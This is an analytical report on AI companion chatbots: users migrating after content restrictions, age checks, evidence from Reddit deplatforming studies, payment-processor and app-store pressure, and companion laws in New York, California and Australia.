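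Regulation brought another restriction when Janitor AI began checking ages in Australia and Brazil on April 24, 2026, and in Britain on June 15, according to RoboRhythms' *Janitor AI Age Verification Not Working and the Fix*, a weak source useful mainly for the dates. Janitor AI's *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK* says that the site did not choose to do this, and that its alternatives were to block those countries or face penalties. Visitors from elsewhere see no change. RoboRhythms ends its guide with alternatives for people who want to skip the check, so other sites can now recruit Janitor AI's dissatisfied users.

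### Models that users run themselves

KoboldAI, which appeared in 2021, is a free program for writing stories with a model on the user's own computer or a rented one. Pygmalion, from early 2023, is a conversational model that volunteers trained from the open model GPT-J. NovelAI, AI Dungeon (for its smaller model, Griffin) and people who wanted no company involved had thus all used models based on GPT-J.

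Running even a small model at home was demanding. A model with 6 billion parameters takes up 12 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, plus more memory for the conversation. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the 12 gigabytes to three, with some loss of quality. SillyTavern can take up to an hour to set up, according to Riverfront Times, and updates sometimes break it. It doesn't include a model, so users must either run one or pay for access to one.

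The best models also belonged to companies with content rules. Zoltkowski told Fortune that GPT-4 was the best competitor for companion chat, even though OpenAI had not really tuned it for this. Users who switched to a model they ran at home therefore gave up some quality to gain control.

No company can change or withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded. The user chooses what to filter, and nobody checks the user's age. Running a model at home is therefore the most complete way to escape a company's rules, and probably the least used. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of relationships with AI, lists the services its 13 interviewees used. Only one used Ollama, a program for running models at home.

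People still need sites where they can find new models, and those sites depend on other companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art and Civitai, which host image models, tightened their rules under pressure from payment companies. Similar pressure on sites that host text models would make new text models harder to find but would not affect copies people already had.

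### Small sites and Character.AI's teenagers

Character.AI's ban on open chat for minors gave small developers a ready market. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and developers replying with advertisements. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," said Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026. He said its core users were about 16 to 25 years old.

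These sites often protected users poorly. On many, users only had to tick a box to prove their age. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone from his Paris flat, could read every conversation, even though his site said they were all encrypted. Minh Luong's site OpenCharacter let people connect models without safety restrictions. He read many chats, found some disturbing, and said most were romantic or sexual roleplay. His users seemed young, but he collected no data on their ages.

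A teenager who moved from Character.AI to one of these sites lost the company's safeguards for minors and found few others. This is the clearest evidence that a strict rule can push some of the people it is meant to protect onto riskier sites, but it doesn't show how many moved.

Even here, Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife, who run the roleplay app AICHIKI from Romania, tightened its rules by raising the minimum age from 13 to 16 and requiring every character to be at least 16. Fancsiki told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away.

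The larger rivals have different rules on sexual content, despite their reputation as unfiltered alternatives. The Riverfront Times ranking lists Kindroid as allowing it and Nomi as limiting it, while PolyBuzz bans it in public and sometimes flags private chats. A service's safety checks don't always match its rules on sex. In 2025, Australia's regulator found gaps in moderation and crisis support at both Nomi and Chai, so users who left a stricter app for either might have had less help even if they gained some freedom.

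### How many people moved

None of the available figures count how many people moved from one service to another. Most of them come from someone with an interest in a large number:

| Destination | Size | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2021 | 40,000 registered users, 10,000 subscribers | CoreWeave, its supplier |
| Janitor AI, September 2023 | 3 million users | Its founder |
| Janitor AI, May 2026 | More than 15 million users in total | The company |
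| OpenCharacter, by June 2026 | 100,000 users | Its founder |
| Seewa AI, by June 2026 | Nearly 400 users | Its founder |

NovelAI has the strongest link to a particular revolt because of its timing and its import feature. It had 10,000 subscribers, a large number compared with the more than 20,000 daily players OpenAI listed for AI Dungeon. But subscribers and daily players are different measures, and some subscribers may never have played AI Dungeon or may have kept playing it.

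There is some independent evidence of Janitor AI's size. Similarweb ranked it the tenth most popular consumer AI app, according to Forbes. Forbes also reported 100 million monthly "visitors", which is hard to reconcile with 15 million total users. The figure probably refers to visits, since 2.5 million daily users would make at least 75 million visits a month. If so, Janitor AI had a little over half the 184 million monthly visits that Similarweb once estimated for Character.AI. It had become a major competitor, but its traffic doesn't show where its users came from.

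Evidence for an exodus from Replika or Character.AI over sexual content is much weaker. The Riverfront Times page calls Character.AI's filter the biggest reason people search for alternatives, but gives no data. It also describes one rival's free plan as both the most generous available and unusable long term. Petitions and forum posts show that some people left, but too few to stop either service from growing.

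Many people also start using another service without leaving the first. Of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers*, 11 used more than one service, and one listed ChatGPT, Grok and Replika. Adding up the users of several services would count such people more than once, and a new account elsewhere doesn't prove that someone has left.

Counting visits instead of people makes the total look even larger. The Bureau cites an analysis that found British users made 46 to 91 million visits a month to 110 companion sites. If the average user made 26 visits a month, as Similarweb estimated for Americans on Character.AI, that traffic would come from 1.8 to 3.5 million people, or fewer if they used several sites.

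A survey avoids some of this double counting. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 20.2% of its British respondents had used an AI companion at least once. Of those, 44% did so at least weekly, or about 9% of the whole sample. But estimates depend heavily on how a survey defines a companion. An earlier survey by the Autonomy Institute, reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, put the share at four in five among Britons aged 18 to 24.

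### What happened after bans on Reddit

Researchers have measured migration much better on public forums. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both communities set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The researchers collected about 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

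They fitted a line to each measure of daily activity, such as the number of posts, and let it jump and change slope when Reddit acted:

yₜ = α₀ + β₀t + αiₜ + βiₜt

Here t is the day, iₜ is 0 before the move and 1 after it, α is the sudden change, and β is the change in trend. The researchers left out 15 days on each side of the move, when activity was unusually erratic. The table gives α as a percentage of the average before the move. Its last row covers only people who used the same name on both sites.

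| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Active users per day | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers per day | −30% | −150% |
| Typical change in one person's posts | −43% | −31% |

A fall can exceed 100% because r/Incels was growing. The model compares the new site with the level the forum was approaching, which was well above its average for the previous four months.

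The study also gives a rough range for how many people moved. By matching usernames, it identified 8,651 people from r/The_Donald, or 11% of those who had posted there before the move, and 286 from r/Incels, or 1.6%. The true shares were probably higher, since many people chose new names. The new site for r/The_Donald had 48% as many posters as the old forum, and the one for r/Incels had 13%, so at most those shares of the old posters resumed posting on the new sites.

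The users who moved had been unusually active on Reddit. Matched members of r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts each there, compared with 37 for all the subreddit's posters. For r/Incels, the averages were 320 and 20. The new sites therefore had more posts per person, although the typical matched member posted less than before.

Tone got worse in one of the two communities. Among posts by the Trump supporters that mentioned their favourite targets, the share that software rated toxic rose by 42% of its earlier level. The other group showed no significant change. If the 42% increase applied to all of the Trump supporters' posts, the daily number of toxic posts on their new site would have been 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64 of the old number, a drop of about a third, even though the average post would have been more toxic.

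Later studies also found that a minority of users became more toxic after bans. In 2020 Reddit banned more than 2,000 communities at once. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit and the rest became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% became much more toxic. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed users to Voat, a less moderated rival. Members of a conspiracy community who had completely left Reddit became much more toxic on Voat, while the effect was less clear for a hate community.

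People who use a fringe site alongside a mainstream one can bring new habits back to the mainstream site. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) compared people active on both Reddit and a fringe site with similar people who used only Reddit. Both groups became more toxic on Reddit after a ban, but in one community the increase was 23% larger among those who used both sites.

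New arrivals can also change the site that receives them. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examined four waves of Reddit bans. In the early waves, so many newcomers arrived together that they formed their own groups and bypassed Voat's established members. By the later waves, toxic behaviour was already normal on Voat, and newcomers fitted in easily. The researchers conclude that a receiving site has only a short time to act before toxic norms become self-sustaining.

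### Whether a strict rule reduces harm or moves it

Companion apps differ from these forums in ways that make both good and bad outcomes more likely. A forum loses much of its value if half its members don't move with it, but a companion app user can switch without persuading anyone else. That user may not be able to recover the same character, though, while forum members can meet the same people on a new site. Toxic forum posts mainly hurt other people, whereas the main worry about companions is their effect on the person using them.

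Cristina López G, a former analyst of online networks, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that closing small companion sites one by one would not work, because "you don't eliminate demand". Demand does survive a ban, but the total harm may still fall. After bans on Reddit, many people did not move elsewhere, and those who did usually posted less.

Total harm depends on what happens to three groups of users: s people who stay under the new rule, q who quit companions altogether, and m who move elsewhere. Let h₀ be the average harm per person before the rule, h₁ the harm to those who stay and h₂ the harm to those who move. The rule reduces total harm if

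s(h₀ − h₁) + qh₀ > m(h₂ − h₀).

Suppose an app has 100,000 users and the harm per user, h₀, is 1. After a new rule, 80,000 stay and face 30% less harm, 5,000 quit and 15,000 move to another service. The rule prevents 29,000 units of harm among those who stay or quit, so it does more harm than good only if the new service is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as the old one. If the rule reduces harm to those who stay by only 5%, that threshold drops to 1.6. A rule that does little for the people who stay can therefore be hard to justify even when few people leave.

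This calculation leaves out newcomers and the distress the change itself causes. A looser site that grows by absorbing another app's users may attract people who would otherwise never have tried a companion, while a stricter app may stop attracting them. The calculation also treats harm as a single number, although a rule could reduce minors' exposure to sexual content while increasing loneliness.

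Nobody has published the figures needed for the calculation. Researchers would have to follow the same people across services, from before a rule took effect to well after, and record how much they used each service and how they were doing. If the rule applied to randomly chosen users first, the other users would be a comparison group. Researchers would also need to survey people who had closed their accounts, since they are the most likely to have moved.

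Such data are rare even on public platforms. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) looked for people banned from Twitter on Gettr, a rival, by assuming that they used the same name on both, and found 454 such accounts. Private companion apps have no public posts to match, and a model run on someone's own computer leaves no company records. A survey may be the only way to find out that those users moved.

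## Payment companies, app stores and laws

Most people who leave for a service with looser content rules still have to install it or pay for it, and the service has to follow the law wherever it operates. A company that loosens its rules to satisfy users may therefore lose card payments, its place in an app store or access to a whole country. Payment companies and app stores can act within days and don't have to give a reason. Lawmakers are much slower, but although a company can change banks, it can't choose which laws apply in the countries where it operates.

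### Card networks and the OnlyFans reversal

An app takes card payments through a bank or payment processor, which connects it to a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network sets rules for the banks, and the banks impose them on the businesses they serve. Because the network can penalise a bank for what one of those businesses sells, a cautious bank may drop an app before the network complains.

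Card networks can act quickly. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub within a week of a New York Times column about videos of abuse on the site. Pornhub then removed every video from uploaders it had not verified.

In April 2021, Mastercard announced stricter rules for sellers of adult content, to take effect that October. Banks had to certify that a seller checked the age and identity of everyone who appeared in the material or uploaded it. The seller also had to review material before publishing it, deal with complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven business days, and let people shown in the material ask for its removal.

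These rules suit filmed sex better than AI roleplay. No real person appears in a text conversation, and a company could not review every private reply without reading everyone's chats. The rules also allow lawful adult content, so they don't in themselves require a text service to ban it.

A separate, vaguer Mastercard rule bars transactions that are illegal or could damage its brand. In July 2025 the game store Steam removed some games with sexual themes. Its owner, Valve, said payment processors had cited that rule. Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites. Both statements could be true if the processors read the rule more strictly than Mastercard did. A company in Valve's position has nobody to contest the decision with, because the processor attributes it to the card network and the network denies requiring it.

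A company that refuses a payment processor's content rules can lose most of its income. Subscriptions brought in just over half of Character.AI's income in August 2026, though it could also rely on advertising. Some processors specialise in adult businesses, but they charge more.

OnlyFans, a site where creators sell subscriptions to photos and videos, shows that this kind of pressure can also disappear quickly. On August 19, 2021, it announced that it would ban sexually explicit material from October 1, while still allowing some nudity. Many creators lived on the income from that material. They protested immediately, and some began sending their subscribers to rival sites. Tim Stokely, the founder and chief executive, told the Financial Times that the banks were to blame and that Mastercard's new rules had played no part, because OnlyFans already complied with them. On August 25, OnlyFans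 suspended the ban, saying it had "secured assurances necessary to support our diverse creator community".

The protest made OnlyFans's private banking problem public, but the company never published the assurances. The banks may have given way because of the publicity, or OnlyFans may have negotiated harder once it saw how much the ban would hurt it. OnlyFans did not want the ban, so its creators were asking for something it already wanted. Latitude was in a similar position in 2021, when it could loosen AI Dungeon's filter only on terms its model supplier accepted. Character.AI's users had a harder task because the company itself wanted to keep pornography out.

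### What Apple and Google allow

Apple reviews apps before they enter its store and can reject an update or remove an app later. Its guidelines exclude overtly sexual or pornographic material, including "explicit descriptions", so the rule covers text as well as pictures. Apps that host user-made material, such as public characters, must filter it and let people report it. Google's store bans content meant to be sexually gratifying. Since 2024, Google has also held developers of AI chatbot apps responsible for what their models generate and required them to let users report offensive replies inside the app.

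Neither store forbids romance with an AI character, though Apple's new age ratings will treat it as adult content. A company that refuses to comply can still run a website, as NovelAI does, but it loses potential customers who look for apps on their phones.

Enforcement against companion apps is hard to study because app stores rarely explain removals. Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, disappeared from Apple's American store in December 2024. MiniMax cited unspecified technical reasons, so Apple may not have been enforcing a content rule. Other apps remained available despite material that seemed close to breaking the stores' rules. Replika advertised "spicy selfies", and in July 2025 xAI added a flirtatious companion called Ani to its Grok app, which Apple's store rated at the time as suitable from age 12.

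Store rules therefore give companies a good reason not to advertise explicit roleplay in a phone app, but a weaker reason to stop a model from writing it in private. That may change as governments start to use the stores' power to enforce their own rules. In March 2026 a spokesperson for the Australian regulator eSafety threatened action involving "gatekeeper services" if AI companies ignored new age rules, according to The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). A regulator can easily reach Apple, but may struggle to collect a fine from a tiny foreign developer.

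### The first companion laws in New York and California

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires operators of systems that simulate a sustained human relationship to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Operators must also tell users that they are talking to an AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users cannot sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

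California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect next, on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Even a small breach could become expensive if it affected many people, though each would have to show an injury.

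SB 243 gives minors little extra protection. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written love scene could fall outside both limits. A company that never asks users' ages is also less likely to know that any of them are minors.

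### Stricter rules for minors from 2027

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter California law on September 10, 2026. Adam's Law, or SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For phone apps, the operating system will usually supply an age bracket. For websites, the state's proposed regulations allow methods such as facial analysis and identity documents, but not a user's own statement of age.

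Most of the other duties begin on July 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings for a minor's account must turn off push notifications and lasting memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule has a partial exception for users aged 16 and 17. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a minor, claiming to have feelings, flattering excessively or encouraging the minor to rely on it for emotional support.

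A company that keeps minors out avoids nearly all of these requirements, though it still has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Adam's Law makes a ban like the one Character.AI introduced in 2025 much harder to reverse, although it doesn't require one. If a new owner let teenagers return to open-ended chat, it would have to build parental controls, assess the risks to children and redesign the characters' behaviour. Even then, the law's two-hour daily limit, the same one Character.AI set at the start of its month-long wind-down, would give many of the heaviest young users less time than they want.

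California's switch from SB 243 to Adam's Law seems to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors with no delayed starting date, but the replacements don't start until July 2027. Read literally, the state's companion laws will contain no limit on sexual material for minors in the first half of 2027, though other laws will still apply.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and lets the state ask a court for damages, the destruction of data or the closure of the chatbot. The prohibited features include pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and holding sexually explicit conversations, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect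 children from AI chatbots* (2026).

The prohibition applies to known minors and to users whose age the company has not checked. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers almost any general chatbot, not just companion apps, with exemptions for narrow uses such as customer service. Civil penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, adds that companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't need a government document, and must delete the age data afterwards.

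### Australia's codes

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes have applied since March 9, 2026. The industry drafted them, and eSafety registered them after deciding that they gave the community appropriate safeguards (*Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet*, 2026). The codes are meant to keep pornography, extreme violence and material on self-harm or eating disorders away from under-18s. A companion service can either stop its models from generating such material or use appropriate age assurance. It must also offer crisis and mental health information.

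When a company breaks a code, eSafety can first direct it to comply. The company risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about $35 million) only if it ignores that direction. This gives it time to correct a mistake, but also lets it put off complying until the regulator notices.

### Which duties reach adults

| Law | All users | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | AI notices; response to self-harm | No additional duties |
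| California SB 243 | AI notice if users could be misled; response to self-harm | Break reminders; narrow limits on sexual material |
| Australian codes | Crisis information | No access to pornography or other restricted material |
| New York, 2027 | Age check, or the restrictions for minors | Ban on a dozen features |
| Adam's Law | Age check, or the protections for minors | Time limits; no romance; memory off by default |

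None of these laws stops a verified adult from having a sexual or romantic conversation with an AI character. They would not have prevented Luka from restoring erotic roleplay to adults in 2023, or OpenAI from bringing back GPT-4o for people over 18. The duties on self-harm do protect adults, so if users demanded an end to crisis messages, an app could change the wording but could not lawfully drop the messages in New York or California.

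Adults who refuse an age check lose much more, because a company may have to treat them as children. For someone who values a companion's memory of several years of conversation, disabling that memory by default would be a far bigger change than filtering explicit scenes.

Lawmakers probably focus on minors partly because the US Constitution's protection of free speech makes it hard to restrict lawful material for adults. Companies face no such limit when they set their own rules. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Kathleen Farley of the industry group Chamber of Progress praised Character.AI's ban as the kind of decision the First Amendment encourages. She added that companies were watching how customers responded and making their own judgments. This also makes voluntary rules weak, because a company can change its mind when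 customers respond badly.

Lawsuits could do more for adults than these statutes do. Meetali Jain, the lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, told the same publication that the next wave of cases would probably concern harms to adults.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

No federal law deals specifically with companion chatbots. The House of Representatives passed a children's online safety package 267 to 117 in June 2026, but left out the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which is harder to satisfy than a list of features to add or remove.

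A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, which also address AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Senators have also introduced separate chatbot bills, including one from July that would prohibit romantic interactions with children and require parental safeguards (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so companies may hope that the federal government will weaken the state laws.

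In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI to explain how they tested the effects on children, made money from engagement and enforced age limits. The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry did not require the companies to change their products, and there is no sign that it has led to a published report or a case.

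The Commission later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate, wider investigation into the risks of advanced models, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Companionship is not the investigation's main subject, but it might still produce evidence about ChatGPT's effects on attached users.

If the Commission brought a case over children's chats, it could seek a remedy more serious than a fine. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a 2022 order that made WW International and its Kurbo programme destroy models built with data from children under 13. A similar order could force a companion company to destroy its model, along with the personalities that adult users had grown attached to.

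### What enforcement has achieved so far

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI in January 2026 was reportedly the first by a state against a companion chatbot company, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The two pioneering companion laws, New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243, are from other states. No penalty under either law has come to light, and outsiders have little information on compliance. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish those figures, but a high number could mean either that a service detects distress well or that many of its users are in distress.

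Enforcement has gone further in Australia. Two months after the codes took effect, eSafety used them to direct a "nudify" service to comply. Such services make fake nude images of real people and are not companion apps, but eSafety (2026) presented the speed of the action as a warning to others. By late June, three nudify services had withdrawn from Australia after enforcement (Digital Policy Alert, *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew*, 2026).

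For companion apps, the best evidence comes from the questions eSafety sent to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI on October 16, 2025, before the codes applied. Afterwards, Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia and removed open-ended chat for minors, and Nomi promised further age checks. Chai replaced free chat with a subscription. Chub AI blocked Australian users.

Every company changed something, or promised to, after receiving a letter that only asked for information. The approaching codes and possible fines must have given the companies more reason to act. Character.AI's changes are the hardest to credit to eSafety, because the company announced its worldwide ban on minors' chats just 13 days after the letter, when it already faced lawsuits in the United States.

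### Whether the laws favour large companies or drive users away

Opponents argue that these laws will burden companies without protecting children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of conflicting rules. Ambrose, who writes for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, considers age verification and outright bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media laws, and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards.

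Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. If age checks, risk assessments and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, they would take less than 1% of Character.AI's income at its August 2026 rate, but half the income of a startup earning $1 million. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. This suggests that OpenAI expected the law to hurt smaller rivals, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from Raine's parents and had a reputation to repair.

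California's Adam's Law requires independent safety audits from 2029, but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. At its August rate, Character.AI's annual revenue was about $64 million, an eighth of that threshold. The penalties, however, depend on the number of children affected, not on the company's income. One negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost up to $5 million, nearly as much as Character.AI's revenue in August. An intentional violation affecting the same number of children could cost up to $15 million.

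The patchwork of laws may also be less of a problem than Ambrose fears. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation too, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states. Small companies can comply with several countries' rules at once when they want to stay. Janitor AI accepted age checks in three countries, even though its team is tiny and it disliked the requirement.

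Chub AI's departure from Australia supports the other half of the objection, that strict rules can put services out of a regulator's reach. How much this mattered for children depends on how many of them used the service. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 0.4% had ever used Chub AI, compared with 5% for Character.AI. There are about 2.5 million people of that age in Australia, so the estimates are

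0.004 × 2,500,000 = 10,000 and 0.05 × 2,500,000 = 125,000.

By this measure, the service that stayed and added age checks had reached about 12 times as many children as Chub AI, which left. The Chub AI figure is very rough, because 0.4% of the sample is only about eight children. Chub AI also had gaps in its moderation and crisis support, so those who lost access gave up few safeguards. eSafety counted the withdrawal as a positive development.

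The regulator did not report where Chub AI's users went. Some may have moved to services with even weaker protections, as some of Character.AI's teenage users probably did. The codes would have let Chub AI keep offering sexual roleplay to adults if it had checked their ages, a rule written to protect children. The company chose to leave Australia instead, so adults there lost access to the whole service too.
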